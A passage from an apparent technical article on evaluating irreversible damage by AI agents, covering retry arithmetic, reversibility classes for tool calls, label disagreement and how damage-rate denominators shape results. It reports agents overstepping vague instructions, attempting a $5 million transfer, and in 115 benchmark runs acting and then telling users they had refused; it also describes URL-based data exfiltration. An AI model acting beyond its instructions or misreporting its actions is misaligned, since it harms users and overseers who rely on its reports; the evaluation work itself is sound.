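A run that passes its task check but does damage counts towards $q$, so $s$ is lower than the published success rate whenever such runs occur. A failed task counts towards $q$ only if a fresh attempt could not succeed either. For example, failing to buy concert tickets before they sell out counts, but a coding agent getting stuck on the wrong file does not, because it can start again with a clean copy.

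A careful agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts and fails irreversibly in 1% has a lower task success rate than a strong agent that succeeds in 90% and fails irreversibly in 5%.

| | Careful agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success per attempt, $s$ | 80% | 90% |
| Irreversible failure per attempt, $q$ | 1% | 5% |
| Failure that the user can retry, $r$ | 19% | 5% |
| One task ends without damage | 98.8% | 94.7% |
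| All of 100 tasks end without damage | 28.9% | 0.4% |
| Expected irreversible failures in 100 tasks | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Expected attempts for 100 tasks | 123 | 105 |

A user who can't retry should prefer the strong agent if finishing the work matters most. But with a single retry, the careful agent moves ahead, with 95.2% of its tasks ending cleanly compared with 94.5% for the strong agent. With unlimited retries, the careful agent needs about 17% more attempts than the strong agent but causes less than a quarter as many irreversible failures. Over 100 tasks, the careful agent has a fair chance of doing no damage, while the strong agent has almost no chance of this.

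Raising the strong agent's success rate would not close the gap. Even if it succeeded every time it didn't fail irreversibly, its chance of finishing a task cleanly would be only 95%. In general, this chance cannot exceed $1-q$.

In this formula, a small cut in $q$ has the same effect as an increase in $s$ that is $s/q$ times as large. That ratio is 18 for the strong agent and 80 for the careful one, so a fixed penalty that counts every irreversible failure as ten ordinary ones would be too small for both.

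The published results of *Task Success Is Not Enough* show a similar reversal if every unauthorised change is counted as irreversible, though many were not, so this is only an illustration. Gemini 3 Flash met the goal most often, in 95.5% of runs, compared with 85.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Excluding successes with unauthorised changes lowers these rates to 85.5% and 81.1%, so Gemini 3 Flash still leads. But it made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of its runs, compared with 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With retries, the formula gives Gemini 3 Flash an 87.3% chance of meeting the goal without an unauthorised change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro a 93.6% chance.

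### When the user does not notice a failure

The calculation assumes, often optimistically, that the user notices every failure that can be retried. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed programming and command-line runs.

If the user notices only a share $v$ of these failures, the chance of a clean success falls to $s/(1-rv)$, and the tasks with unnoticed failures stay undone. With $v$ at 50%, the careful agent completes 88.4% of tasks cleanly and does damage in 1.1%, while the strong agent completes 92.3% cleanly and does damage in 5.1%. The careful agent completes more tasks cleanly than the strong agent only if the user notices more than about 76% of these failures.

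Whether a user can catch 76% of failed runs depends on how they check. Rahman and colleagues asked language models to identify the failed runs in a set of programming tasks. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, enough to favour the careful agent, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%.

A false alarm can lead a user to rerun a task that had already succeeded, which risks damage again. Judging from its results, GPT-5.5 also flagged about 55% of the correct runs as failures. If a user retried whenever a judge with those error rates reported a failure, the chance of damage per task would roughly double, to about 2.5% for the careful agent and 11% for the strong one.

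### When attempts fail for the same reason

The formula also treats each attempt as independent, with the same odds. In practice, an agent that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, because some tasks are harder than others.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, with eight separate attempts at each chain. The weakest agent completed the chain in 39% of its attempts. If the outcomes of those attempts had been unrelated, it would have completed about 98% of the chains at least once. Even the best agent completed only 84% of the chains at least once, and 19 chains were never completed by any agent.

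*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the same effect on single coding problems using the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between problems rather than chance differences between attempts. The median was 0.74.

Retrying in the same session can help less than independent attempts would, because the failed attempt stays in the text the agent reads. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) examined a coding agent that solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6%.

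*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that differences between tasks make pass@k lower and pass^k higher than they would be if attempts were independent. The gap between the measured pass^k and the value predicted for independent attempts shows how far the attempts are from independent.

Retrying a task the agent can't do wastes attempts and also risks irreversible damage. Even if each attempt has only a small chance of causing damage, the damage will eventually happen if the user keeps retrying.

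In an extreme case, all the failures that the user can retry are on impossible tasks, every attempt carries the same risk of damage, and the user gives up after ten attempts. The careful agent then completes 80% of tasks cleanly and does damage in 2.6%, up from 1.2%. The strong agent completes 90% and does damage in 6.8%. Retries add damage without completing any extra tasks. The careful agent still does less damage, but it finishes more work than the strong agent only if retries succeed.

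### When the retry does the damage

The most fragile assumption is that a failed attempt changes nothing. A payment may go through even though the confirmation never arrives. If the agent sees only an error message and tries again, it will pay twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated this situation with two office tasks. In one, the agent activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. The tools sometimes timed out after completing their work, and the agent had instructions to retry a failed call without checking.

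| Fault level | Customer task: success | Customer task: duplicate actions | Invoice task: success | Invoice task: duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Medium | 84% | 44% | 96% | 52% |
| High | 64% | 72% | 96% | 76% |

Given the overall rates of success and duplication, at least 72% of the invoice runs at the highest fault level must have both succeeded and duplicated an action. When software checked whether an action had already taken effect before allowing a retry, the share of runs with duplicates fell to 20% in both tasks at that level and to zero at the lowest.

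The researchers tested one inexpensive model, with 25 runs in each setting, and told the agent to retry blindly. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents repeat actions, but they show that a retry meant to recover from a failure can cause one. Some repeated actions, such as a second message to a customer, are also harder to undo than a duplicate invoice entry, which is easy to delete.

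Retries that repeat an irreversible action can reverse the ranking of the two agents. If a share $u$ of retries do this, the chance of ending without damage becomes $s/(1-r(1-u))$. At $u = 20\%$, the careful agent is barely ahead, with a 94.3% chance against 93.8% for the strong agent. Above about 24%, the careful agent does more damage than the strong agent because it fails more often and so retries more.

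The argument for a heavier weight is therefore strongest where a failed attempt has no lasting effects, such as a coding task in a disposable copy of the project. It is weaker for agents that send messages or move money, unless their tools can detect repeated requests. For those agents, an evaluator should measure damage over the whole sequence of attempts, without resetting the environment between them.

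### Permanent is not the same as serious

The main objection to the metric is that it measures whether a failure is permanent, not how much harm it does. A stray email to a colleague counts because it can't be undone, though it is usually trivial. If an agent takes a hospital's records system offline for an afternoon, the outage may do grave harm, but it doesn't count if the agent can restore every record.

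Lost time alone should not make a failure count as irreversible. The patients cannot get back the afternoon of the outage, and PocketOS's customers cannot get back the weekend they spent without their bookings, but every failure uses up time that nobody can recover. If lost time counted, every failure would be irreversible and the category would be useless. It is better to accept that some repairable failures are worse than some permanent ones.

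The objection also limits the retry calculation. The formula gives the chance of avoiding irreversible failure, which is a good guide to the chance of avoiding serious harm only if the two agents' failures are about equally bad. If the strong agent's irreversible failures were all stray emails and the careful agent's were all deleted databases, most people would choose the strong agent despite its 5% rate.

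The benchmarks don't measure how much harm a change did. Chen and colleagues record each harm as present or absent, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a change was authorised and who could see it. Rahman and colleagues did have their judges rate severity separately from reversibility. Most of the actions they flagged were both severe and irreversible, but that is partly because they were looking for unsafe actions, so it doesn't show that irreversible mistakes in general tend to be severe.

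The metric can still support the narrower claim that, in a stated share of runs, the agent did something unwanted that it could not undo. A user can see from that share how often careful checking after the run would come too late, and so how much depends on preventing the action or keeping a backup out of the agent's reach. A severity score alone doesn't provide this, because the agent can repair some severe failures, and those call for fast detection instead.

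Reversibility is also easier to agree on than severity. Two evaluators who disagree about the importance of a deleted folder can still agree on whether the agent had any way to restore it. The damage rate is therefore suitable for comparing agents on the same tasks, where the possible damage is similar. Comparing an email assistant with a database administration agent also requires severity weights.

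## Sorting tool calls by whether they can be undone

An evaluator can sort tool calls before running the agent by asking what could restore the earlier state if the agent made each call by mistake. This shows where irreversible damage could happen, so the evaluator knows which tools to build tests around and which changes to look for afterwards. Sorting doesn't measure how often the agent fails, because a permanent action can also be correct, such as emailing an invoice to the right customer.

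### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, R0 to R4. They assigned a class to each of 536 tools from 20 servers (programs that offer tools to agents) and collected the results in a registry. The examples below come from that registry.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Listing the changes chosen for the next Git commit (a saved version of a project) | Act freely |
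| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Making a Git commit | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next commit | Ask every time |
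| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Running a command that changes a database | Never act without approval |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets the three conditions for exact restoration given earlier: a full record exists, the agent can restore the previous state unaided, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If a call fails a condition, that condition usually indicates the right class. The call is R4 if there is no record, and R3 if there is a record but only an administrator can use it. An audit log often meets only the first condition, because it can show what an access setting used to be without giving the agent permission to change it back.

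R3 also includes every change to access, credentials or availability, even those the agent could reverse on its own, so the classes don't exactly match irreversible damage. An unwanted R4 call always counts as irreversible damage, but an unwanted R3 call counts only if the agent needs someone else's help to reverse it.

### Disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later, because the recipient may already have read it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that sends a supplier an offer, then withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal works, but none of the agent's tools can undo what the supplier did. The only protection is to delay the offer until the decision is final.

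For the same reason, a backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure. An organisation using the scheme may move other calls to a lower class if it records the reason, such as that it saves a copy of every file before the agent edits it.

What counts as disclosure is less clear when a change triggers an automatic notification. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar may send an email to every guest. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental messages and classify the change by whether the agent can reverse it. An evaluator who counted the emails as disclosure would put the same call in R4.

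Calls that only fetch information can also disclose it. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so an agent that has read a password and then opens an attacker's link may give the password away. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this on recorded runs. Once the agent had read any data, the rule assigned R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. The rule flagged the responsible action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify that action. A simpler rule that flagged every write caught 18. The other 11 were caught only because the rule treated web visits as possible leaks. Approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs rose only slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904.

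### The same tool with different arguments

The arguments of a call, which are the values the agent passes to the tool, can change its class. A file-editing tool may have a preview option that makes the call R0 because nothing is changed. Without that option, the call rewrites the file. One browser tool in the registry searches the text of a page, but it also has an option to save the results to a file. An R0 rating suggested during Waghmare and Sufi's review did not account for that option.

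Their classifier first classes each call by the broadest effect the tool can have, and lowers the class only when the arguments match a specific safe form. A missing or unexpected argument leaves the higher class in place, and an unrecognised tool gets R4. A call doesn't qualify for a lower class just because it lacks an alarming word such as "delete", since even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that writes.

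The classifier has 58 lowering rules for 40 tools, and it gave the expected class in all 738 checks. But the researchers derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows its rules, not that the rules are right.

### Two other schemes

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They classify actions because users change their minds while an agent is working, and the class determines the consequences of the change. If the new request conflicts with a reversible action, the agent only has to undo that action. A compensable action always leaves some loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full.

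Zhai and colleagues use the misleading name "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether performed once or twice, and Trofimov and Novikov give deletion as an example. An evaluator who combined labels from the two papers could treat a deletion as harmless.

Zhai and colleagues also summarise a whole task by its reversibility ratio,

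$$\rho=\frac{\text{number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible}}{\text{number of available tools}}.$$

This ratio counts tools, not calls. An agent with three reading tools and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.75 whether it sends one email or fifty. The paper infers that at least a share $1-\rho$ of an agent's actions will have unavoidable negative effects, but that holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally. In the paper's test scenarios, the first eight steps are all idempotent or reversible. The scenarios also use simulated tools with labels assigned in advance, so the experiments don't test whether anyone could label real tools correctly.

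POLAR, a program that checks each call before the agent makes it, looks for a way back instead of assigning a fixed class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, wrote down by hand which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a call, the program searches these relations for a sequence of calls that would undo it, and checks some conditions against the current database. Each step $u$ of the sequence gets a score:

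$$\phi(u)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if it restores the earlier state}\\ w(1-\ell) & \text{if it compensates at a loss}\\ 0 & \text{if the effect is permanent or reaches an outsider.}\end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the confidence of the person who wrote the relation, and $\ell$ is the loss, such as a cancellation fee, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a sequence is the lowest score among its steps. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

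The program scores a sequence by its weakest step, so a single irreversible effect brings the score to zero, as it should. But ten steps that each lose a tenth of a booking's value score the same as one such step. The program adds up the losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

POLAR never carries out the undo sequence, so its scores depend on untested relations. When Kang and colleagues tested it on a successor to τ-bench, average task reward rose with POLAR in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. With one model on the airline tasks, they also tried a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program. The search for an inverse may therefore have added nothing to the effect of blocking calls.

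### Cancelling a booking under each scheme

Suppose an agent cancels a flight that the passenger wanted to keep. The obvious repair is to book it again.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, the cancellation is R2 if the same seat is on sale at a known and acceptable price, R3 if only an airline employee can reinstate the booking, and R4 if the flight has filled up and nobody can reinstate it. It is not R1, because the new booking is a different reservation. An evaluator labelling the tool before any run doesn't know which class will apply, so the tool starts at R4, and a rule can lower the class for bookings that the agent can replace.

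Under Zhai and colleagues' scheme, the cancellation is compensable if a new booking is acceptable and irreversible if it isn't. The scheme has no class for a repair that needs an employee.

Kang and colleagues classify the cancellation as compensable because rebooking creates a new reservation number. The compensable sequences that POLAR approved scored 0.855 or 0.81, which pass the threshold of 0.80 but would fail one of 0.90. A confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, for example, give 0.855. The losses are fixed in advance, so the score doesn't depend on what a replacement ticket costs that day. In the experiments, however, cancellation was one of the two airline calls that POLAR blocked most often, because the search found no complete way to undo it.

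Cancelling can also repair a mistaken booking. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It notices that it has overspent and cancels both, but the flight is non-refundable, so the €900 is lost. Zhai and colleagues list a booked ticket as compensable because the agent can cancel it for a fee, but this is true only of some fares.

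The schemes disagree more sharply about email. Waghmare and Sufi rate a message to an outsider R4, and POLAR scores it zero, but Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. For an agent that mostly writes email, the choice of scheme could determine whether nearly all or almost none of its mistakes count as irreversible.

### How far labels disagree

Many tools come with their own labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The standard's maintainers warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so the hints are only as reliable as the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

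Hints are often missing as well. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In Trofimov and Novikov's count of 98,291 tools, only 12.9% had a meaningful destructive or non-destructive mark. Most of the marks were on tools also marked read-only, where they have no meaning. None of the four hints can express compensation.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reached outside systems became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 ended up in a different class from the one in the registry, 85 of them higher and 33 lower.

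Most of the agreement came from read-only tools. Of the 178 tools in registry classes R1 to R4, only 83 (47%) had the same class under the hints. If an evaluator treated R3 and R4 as the classes for tools that could do irreversible damage, they would select 137 of the 481 tools using the registry and 171 using the hints, with 119 in both sets. The hints marked ten of the registry's R4 tools as read-only.

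In a separate check, Sufi reviewed 150 of the registry's draft labels with help from an AI system and gave ratings for 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The reviewer's labels mostly matched the registry's for calls that change nothing and calls that are permanent. They matched for only 17 of the 80 tools in between, where the label depends on what recovery would take. The reviewer placed 91 of the 148 tools in R3 or R4, compared with 67 in the registry.

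Neither comparison measures accuracy, because neither includes a set of correct answers. The registry is a draft that its authors prepared with AI assistance. The conversion from hints can never produce R2, so it had to disagree with the registry on all 13 of the R2 tools it covered. The reviewer was one of the registry's two authors and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions, such as who might have seen a change, rather than mistakes.

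The 51% match (75 of 148) also depends on how the researchers chose the sample. They included every R1 and R2 tool, although these make up only 9% of the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%, even though no label would change.

People and models agree more when the question is simpler. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge whether each tool could do something destructive. The models agreed on 89% of tools, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two human annotators then agreed on their own labels for a smaller sample, and these matched the AI labels on 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about. In all five mismatches, the AI label was "destructive" but the annotators considered the action reversible or harmless, as with renaming a project.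 Relying on AI labels would therefore tend to overstate the number of destructive tools.

### When the undo does the damage

For many tools, evaluators can check a label by making the call and then trying to reverse it, so they depend less on the label being right. Waghmare and Sufi did this for text files, Git, SQLite and three web browsers. In their most important tests, a second person changed something between the agent's mistake and the repair. In the file test described earlier, restoring the saved original wiped out a colleague's new paragraph. The same thing can happen in a database or a code repository.

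| The agent's action | A colleague's later change | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Edits the same line | Restore the saved file | The colleague's edit is lost |
| Edits a file | Edits the same line | Merge the versions | The merge stops and leaves both changes in place |
| Creates a database table | Adds a row to it | Delete the table | The row is lost |
| Makes a Git commit | Makes another commit | Remove the latest commit | The colleague's commit leaves the branch and the agent's stays |
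| Changes a database row | Changes a different row | Put back the old value | The agent's change is undone and the colleague's stays |
| Changes a database row | Changes the same row | Put back the old value if the row is unchanged | Nothing happens, and the colleague's value stays |

Deleting the table is the most misleading of these repairs. It returns the database to its starting state, so an evaluator who compared only the states before and after would record a perfect recovery, even though the agent had destroyed a colleague's work. That loss may be worse than the stray table the agent was trying to clean up. Restoring the initial state does damage whenever somebody has built on the later one.

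An undo can guard against this by first checking whether anything has changed since the agent acted. In the tests, this check always preserved the colleague's work, but it left the agent's mistake for a person to fix when the two changes overlapped. A call that was R1 when the agent made it can therefore become R3 a minute later because someone else has edited the same line.

### When the undo depends on preparation or luck

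Other tests showed that recovery can depend on what someone saved beforehand. SQLite has a rollback command that cancels unfinished changes, but the agent's database tool makes each change final before it returns a result, so the command had nothing to cancel. When the researchers had recorded the old values first, they could restore them. The registry's R4 label for this tool is right unless the agent has saved the old values, in which case it is too high.

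Whether a call could be undone also depended on small differences in circumstances. The R3 tool in the table of classes clears Git's list of changes chosen for the next commit. Adding a file again restored the list if the user had chosen all the changes in that file. If the user had chosen only some, adding the file again listed all of them, and the original selection was lost.

Closing a browser tab was the least predictable action. If the page had saved the text locally after each edit, all of it came back in every browser. If the page had saved only the first edit, opening it afresh recovered only that edit. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, even when the researchers reopened the closed tab. Text in plain text boxes came back in Chromium and Firefox when the tab was reopened, but not after the whole browser was restarted. The registry puts closing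 a browser in R3, and the reviewer chose R4. Either could be right, depending on the page and the browser.

These experiments can disprove a claim that an undo always works, but they can't show how often undo works in general, because the researchers picked cases likely to be revealing and tried most of them with only two sample texts. They also made the second person's change before the repair began, so they did not test what happens when the change and the repair occur at the same time.

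### Labelling in practice

An evaluator should label each call rather than each tool. A tool that runs database commands could count the rows in a table or delete the table, so a single label for the tool is too broad to be useful. When the evaluator can't tell from a call's arguments whether its effects can be undone, as with a tool that runs any program the agent writes, the safe choice is the least reversible class. However, a label that covers everything an agent does doesn't help the evaluator choose what to test.

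Each label should record the backup and permissions it assumes. For example, overwriting a project file might be R1 if last night's copy is complete, the agent is allowed to restore it, and nobody has edited the file since it was made, R3 if someone has edited the file, and R4 if there is no copy. Another evaluator can then see whether a disagreement is about the tool or the backup. Each label also needs a date, because a change to a tool, such as the one Railway made to its API, can make an old label wrong.

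Finally, the evaluator should test the undo in a copy of the environment, using the agent's own permissions, and include a case where someone else has changed something since the call. The test must check that the mistake is gone and that the other person's work is still there. If the undo fails, the call moves to a higher class, at least under those conditions. Such a test can't lower the class of a disclosure, because a sealed copy of the environment has no outsiders to read the message.

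## Choosing the tasks and the denominator

After labelling the calls that could do irreversible damage, an evaluator chooses tasks in which an agent might make such a call by mistake. The choice of tasks can affect the damage rate more than the choice of agent does. An agent that only summarises documents will have a damage rate of zero, and so will one that manages a database without permission to delete anything, but neither result is evidence that the agent is careful. To interpret a damage rate, readers need to know how often the agent had an opportunity to do damage.

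### One set of runs, five rates

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks and runs each one ten times, making 1,000 runs. Every run contains 250 tool calls, of which 50 are mutating. In 20 of the tasks, the agent could permanently destroy something in the environment, such as the only copy of a folder. The agent makes 50 damaging calls, which occur in 40 runs across 12 tasks.

| Denominator | Total | With damage | Damage rate |
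|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 250,000 | 50 | 0.02% |
| Mutating calls | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Runs | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Tasks, with ten attempts at each | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Runs with an opportunity | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The agent's developer could truthfully publish 0.02%, and a critic could truthfully publish 20%.

The rate per call is the easiest to dilute. If the agent made twice as many read-only calls in each run, its rate per call would fall to 0.011% even though it destroyed the same folders. Counting only mutating calls prevents this, but an agent that saves a document after every sentence still gets a lower rate than one that saves it once at the end.

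Rates per call also look small beside the risk that a user takes in a whole run. If each mutating call does damage with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of damage in a run of $m$ such calls is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p=0.1\%$, this is about 4.9% for a run of 50 mutating calls and 39% for a run of 500. The invented agent's rate per run is lower, at 4%, because some of its runs contain several damaging calls. The formula overstates the rate per run when damaging calls cluster, which can happen when an agent mistakes a live folder for a disposable one and deletes from it repeatedly.

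The rate per task depends on the number of attempts. The agent caused damage on 12 tasks when it attempted each one ten times, but it would have done so on only four, on average, with a single attempt at each.

For the rate per opportunity, the evaluator has to decide what an opportunity is. The table uses a property of the task, that something irreplaceable was within the agent's reach, which the evaluator can establish before any run. Another possibility is to count only the runs in which the agent got as far as the dangerous decision. If the agent opened the irreplaceable folder in 160 of the 200 runs, then

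$$\underbrace{0.20}_{\text{runs with an opportunity}}\times\underbrace{0.80}_{\text{agent reaches it}}\times\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{agent does damage}}=0.04.$$

The evaluator's choice of tasks sets the first factor. The second depends largely on the agent's competence and the third on its judgement. A less competent agent might reach the folder in only 40 of the 200 runs and damage it in half of those. Its rate would be 2% per run, half that of the other agent, even though its judgement is worse.

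### Agents that look safe because they do nothing

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agents that operate a phone by reading the screen and tapping on it. In one example, a user asks for a song, and the app requires a paid subscription to download it. The safe choice is to ask the user, and the unsafe one is to tap the button and pay. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also spends no money, but only because it failed to do anything relevant.

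The researchers collected 700 such moments from sessions on real Android phones, covering more than 130 apps. They gave eight agents the user's request, the recent history and the current screen, and asked each for its next action. They classified each action as safe, unsafe or neither. The table shows results for four of the agents on the 684 moments that a program could score.

| Agent | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | No useful action (%) | Safe share of safe and unsafe actions (%) |
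|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |

AutoGLM 9B, a small model, had the second-lowest unsafe rate of the eight agents. An evaluator who recorded only harm would call it 90.5% harmless, although it made the safe choice in 19.0% of the moments. On a subset of 102 harder screens, it took no relevant action, so its unsafe rate was zero.

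Tang and colleagues also made agents look safer by impairing them. When they removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments, the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

The plain unsafe rate is still defensible, because the phone's owner loses no money when the agent taps the wrong place, whatever the reason. But the next update that helps the agent read the screen could remove this protection. Dividing by the relevant actions avoids this problem but bases each agent's rate on a different set of moments. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from the 28.5% of moments in which it managed a relevant action, and those may have been the easy ones. Publishing all three shares is better, because readers can calculate either rate from them.

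The "no useful action" category also contains some sensible behaviour. In 98 of its 2,390 cases, the agent asked the user for help where the answer key expected a particular tap. Counting these as safe raised each agent's safe rate by at most 4.8 percentage points. Many of the unsafe actions, such as granting an app a permission, are reversible, so the percentages are not rates of irreversible failure. The three-way split would work equally well for measuring irreversible failure.

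Even an agent that deliberately holds back may have no good reason to. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) included 175 cases in which the agent should change nothing, and gave credit only if it first looked up the facts that showed why. They tested five models, each in two harnesses (a harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls). Success ranged from 34.3% to 72.6%.

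The same agents did much better when they only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, with success rates from 77.9% to 97.7%. One of them, GLM-5.2 in the ZCode harness, tied for the highest score on that written test but scored lowest on the 175 cases. Lin and colleagues also found that agents may look up relevant information and still act without decisive support for the action. A test that only asks an agent for its opinion is therefore a poor substitute for one that gives it tools.

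### Tasks in pairs

If every task in a test is a trap, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second changes a single detail of the instruction, the data or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. For example, a document's own properties may give its year as 2024 while the official register lists 2025.

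The benchmark contains 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. Its main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses without reading the task can expect at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, running each model once per task. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. The two best models had almost the same paired accuracy but behaved differently.

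| Model | Right when it should act (%) | Right when it should not (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the better of the two models for someone worried about irreversible damage, though it leaves more work unfinished. The paired score alone doesn't show this, so an evaluator should publish both of its components.

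The models were about as cautious when the stakes were higher. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and in 61.8% of those that asked only for a report. In the tasks where the reason for stopping emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information, so most of these failures were not due to a failure to look.

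In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had refused. An evaluator who read only the final message would record these runs as safe. The percentage depends on the denominator. Of the 115 runs, 98 were on the 131 tasks that involved changing something. Across 17 models, there were 2,227 runs on those tasks, so the rate was about 4.4%. For GPT-5.1 it was 10.1%.

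False claims of this kind can arise without an intention to deceive. Seven models cancelled a flight and only afterwards pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, so their refusal came too late to save the original booking.

In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account happened to hold too little money. A count of completed damage would miss all three attempts. An evaluator should therefore check that the damaging call would work if an agent made it, and record failed attempts separately.

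### Vague instructions

Most real instructions leave something out. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, one detail determines whether to act or stop, but an evaluator can also vary how vague an instruction is. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings combined four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two settings for how far a mistake would spread. The environment and the correct action stayed the same.

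The agents ran without asking for permission before each command. After each run, a program compared the environment with its starting state and checked the command log. A run was a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. It was an overstep if the agent acted on the wrong target, did more than the job required, or both. If the agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan the agent never carried out.

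The first two columns of percentages and the questions below come from the paper, and the other two columns follow from its figures.

| Harness and model | Safe success (%) | Overstep (%) | No action (%) | Asked a question (%) | Overstep, among runs with an action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 52.3 | 38.3 | 58.5 |
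| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 42.5 | 10.5 | 56.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 51.9 | 31.8 | 67.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 17.0 | 1.7 | 55.8 |

The paper's abstract reports oversteps in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages count only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The denominator also changes the ranking. DeepSeek-v4 has the highest rate over all runs, 46.3%, but ties for the lowest among runs with an action. When it acted, it was about as likely as the other agents to overstep, but it acted far more often and almost never asked a question. For someone giving it a vague task, the rate over all runs is the relevant one.

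Ji and colleagues also report under-completion rates of 38.3% to 69.2%, defined as the share of runs in which the agent neither did the intended thing nor overstepped. Under that definition, the rates of safe success, overstepping and under-completion could total at most 100%, but the published rates total between 115% and 121%. The under-completion figure probably includes runs in which the agent did something else instead of the intended task. The "no action" column above is a better measure of restraint.

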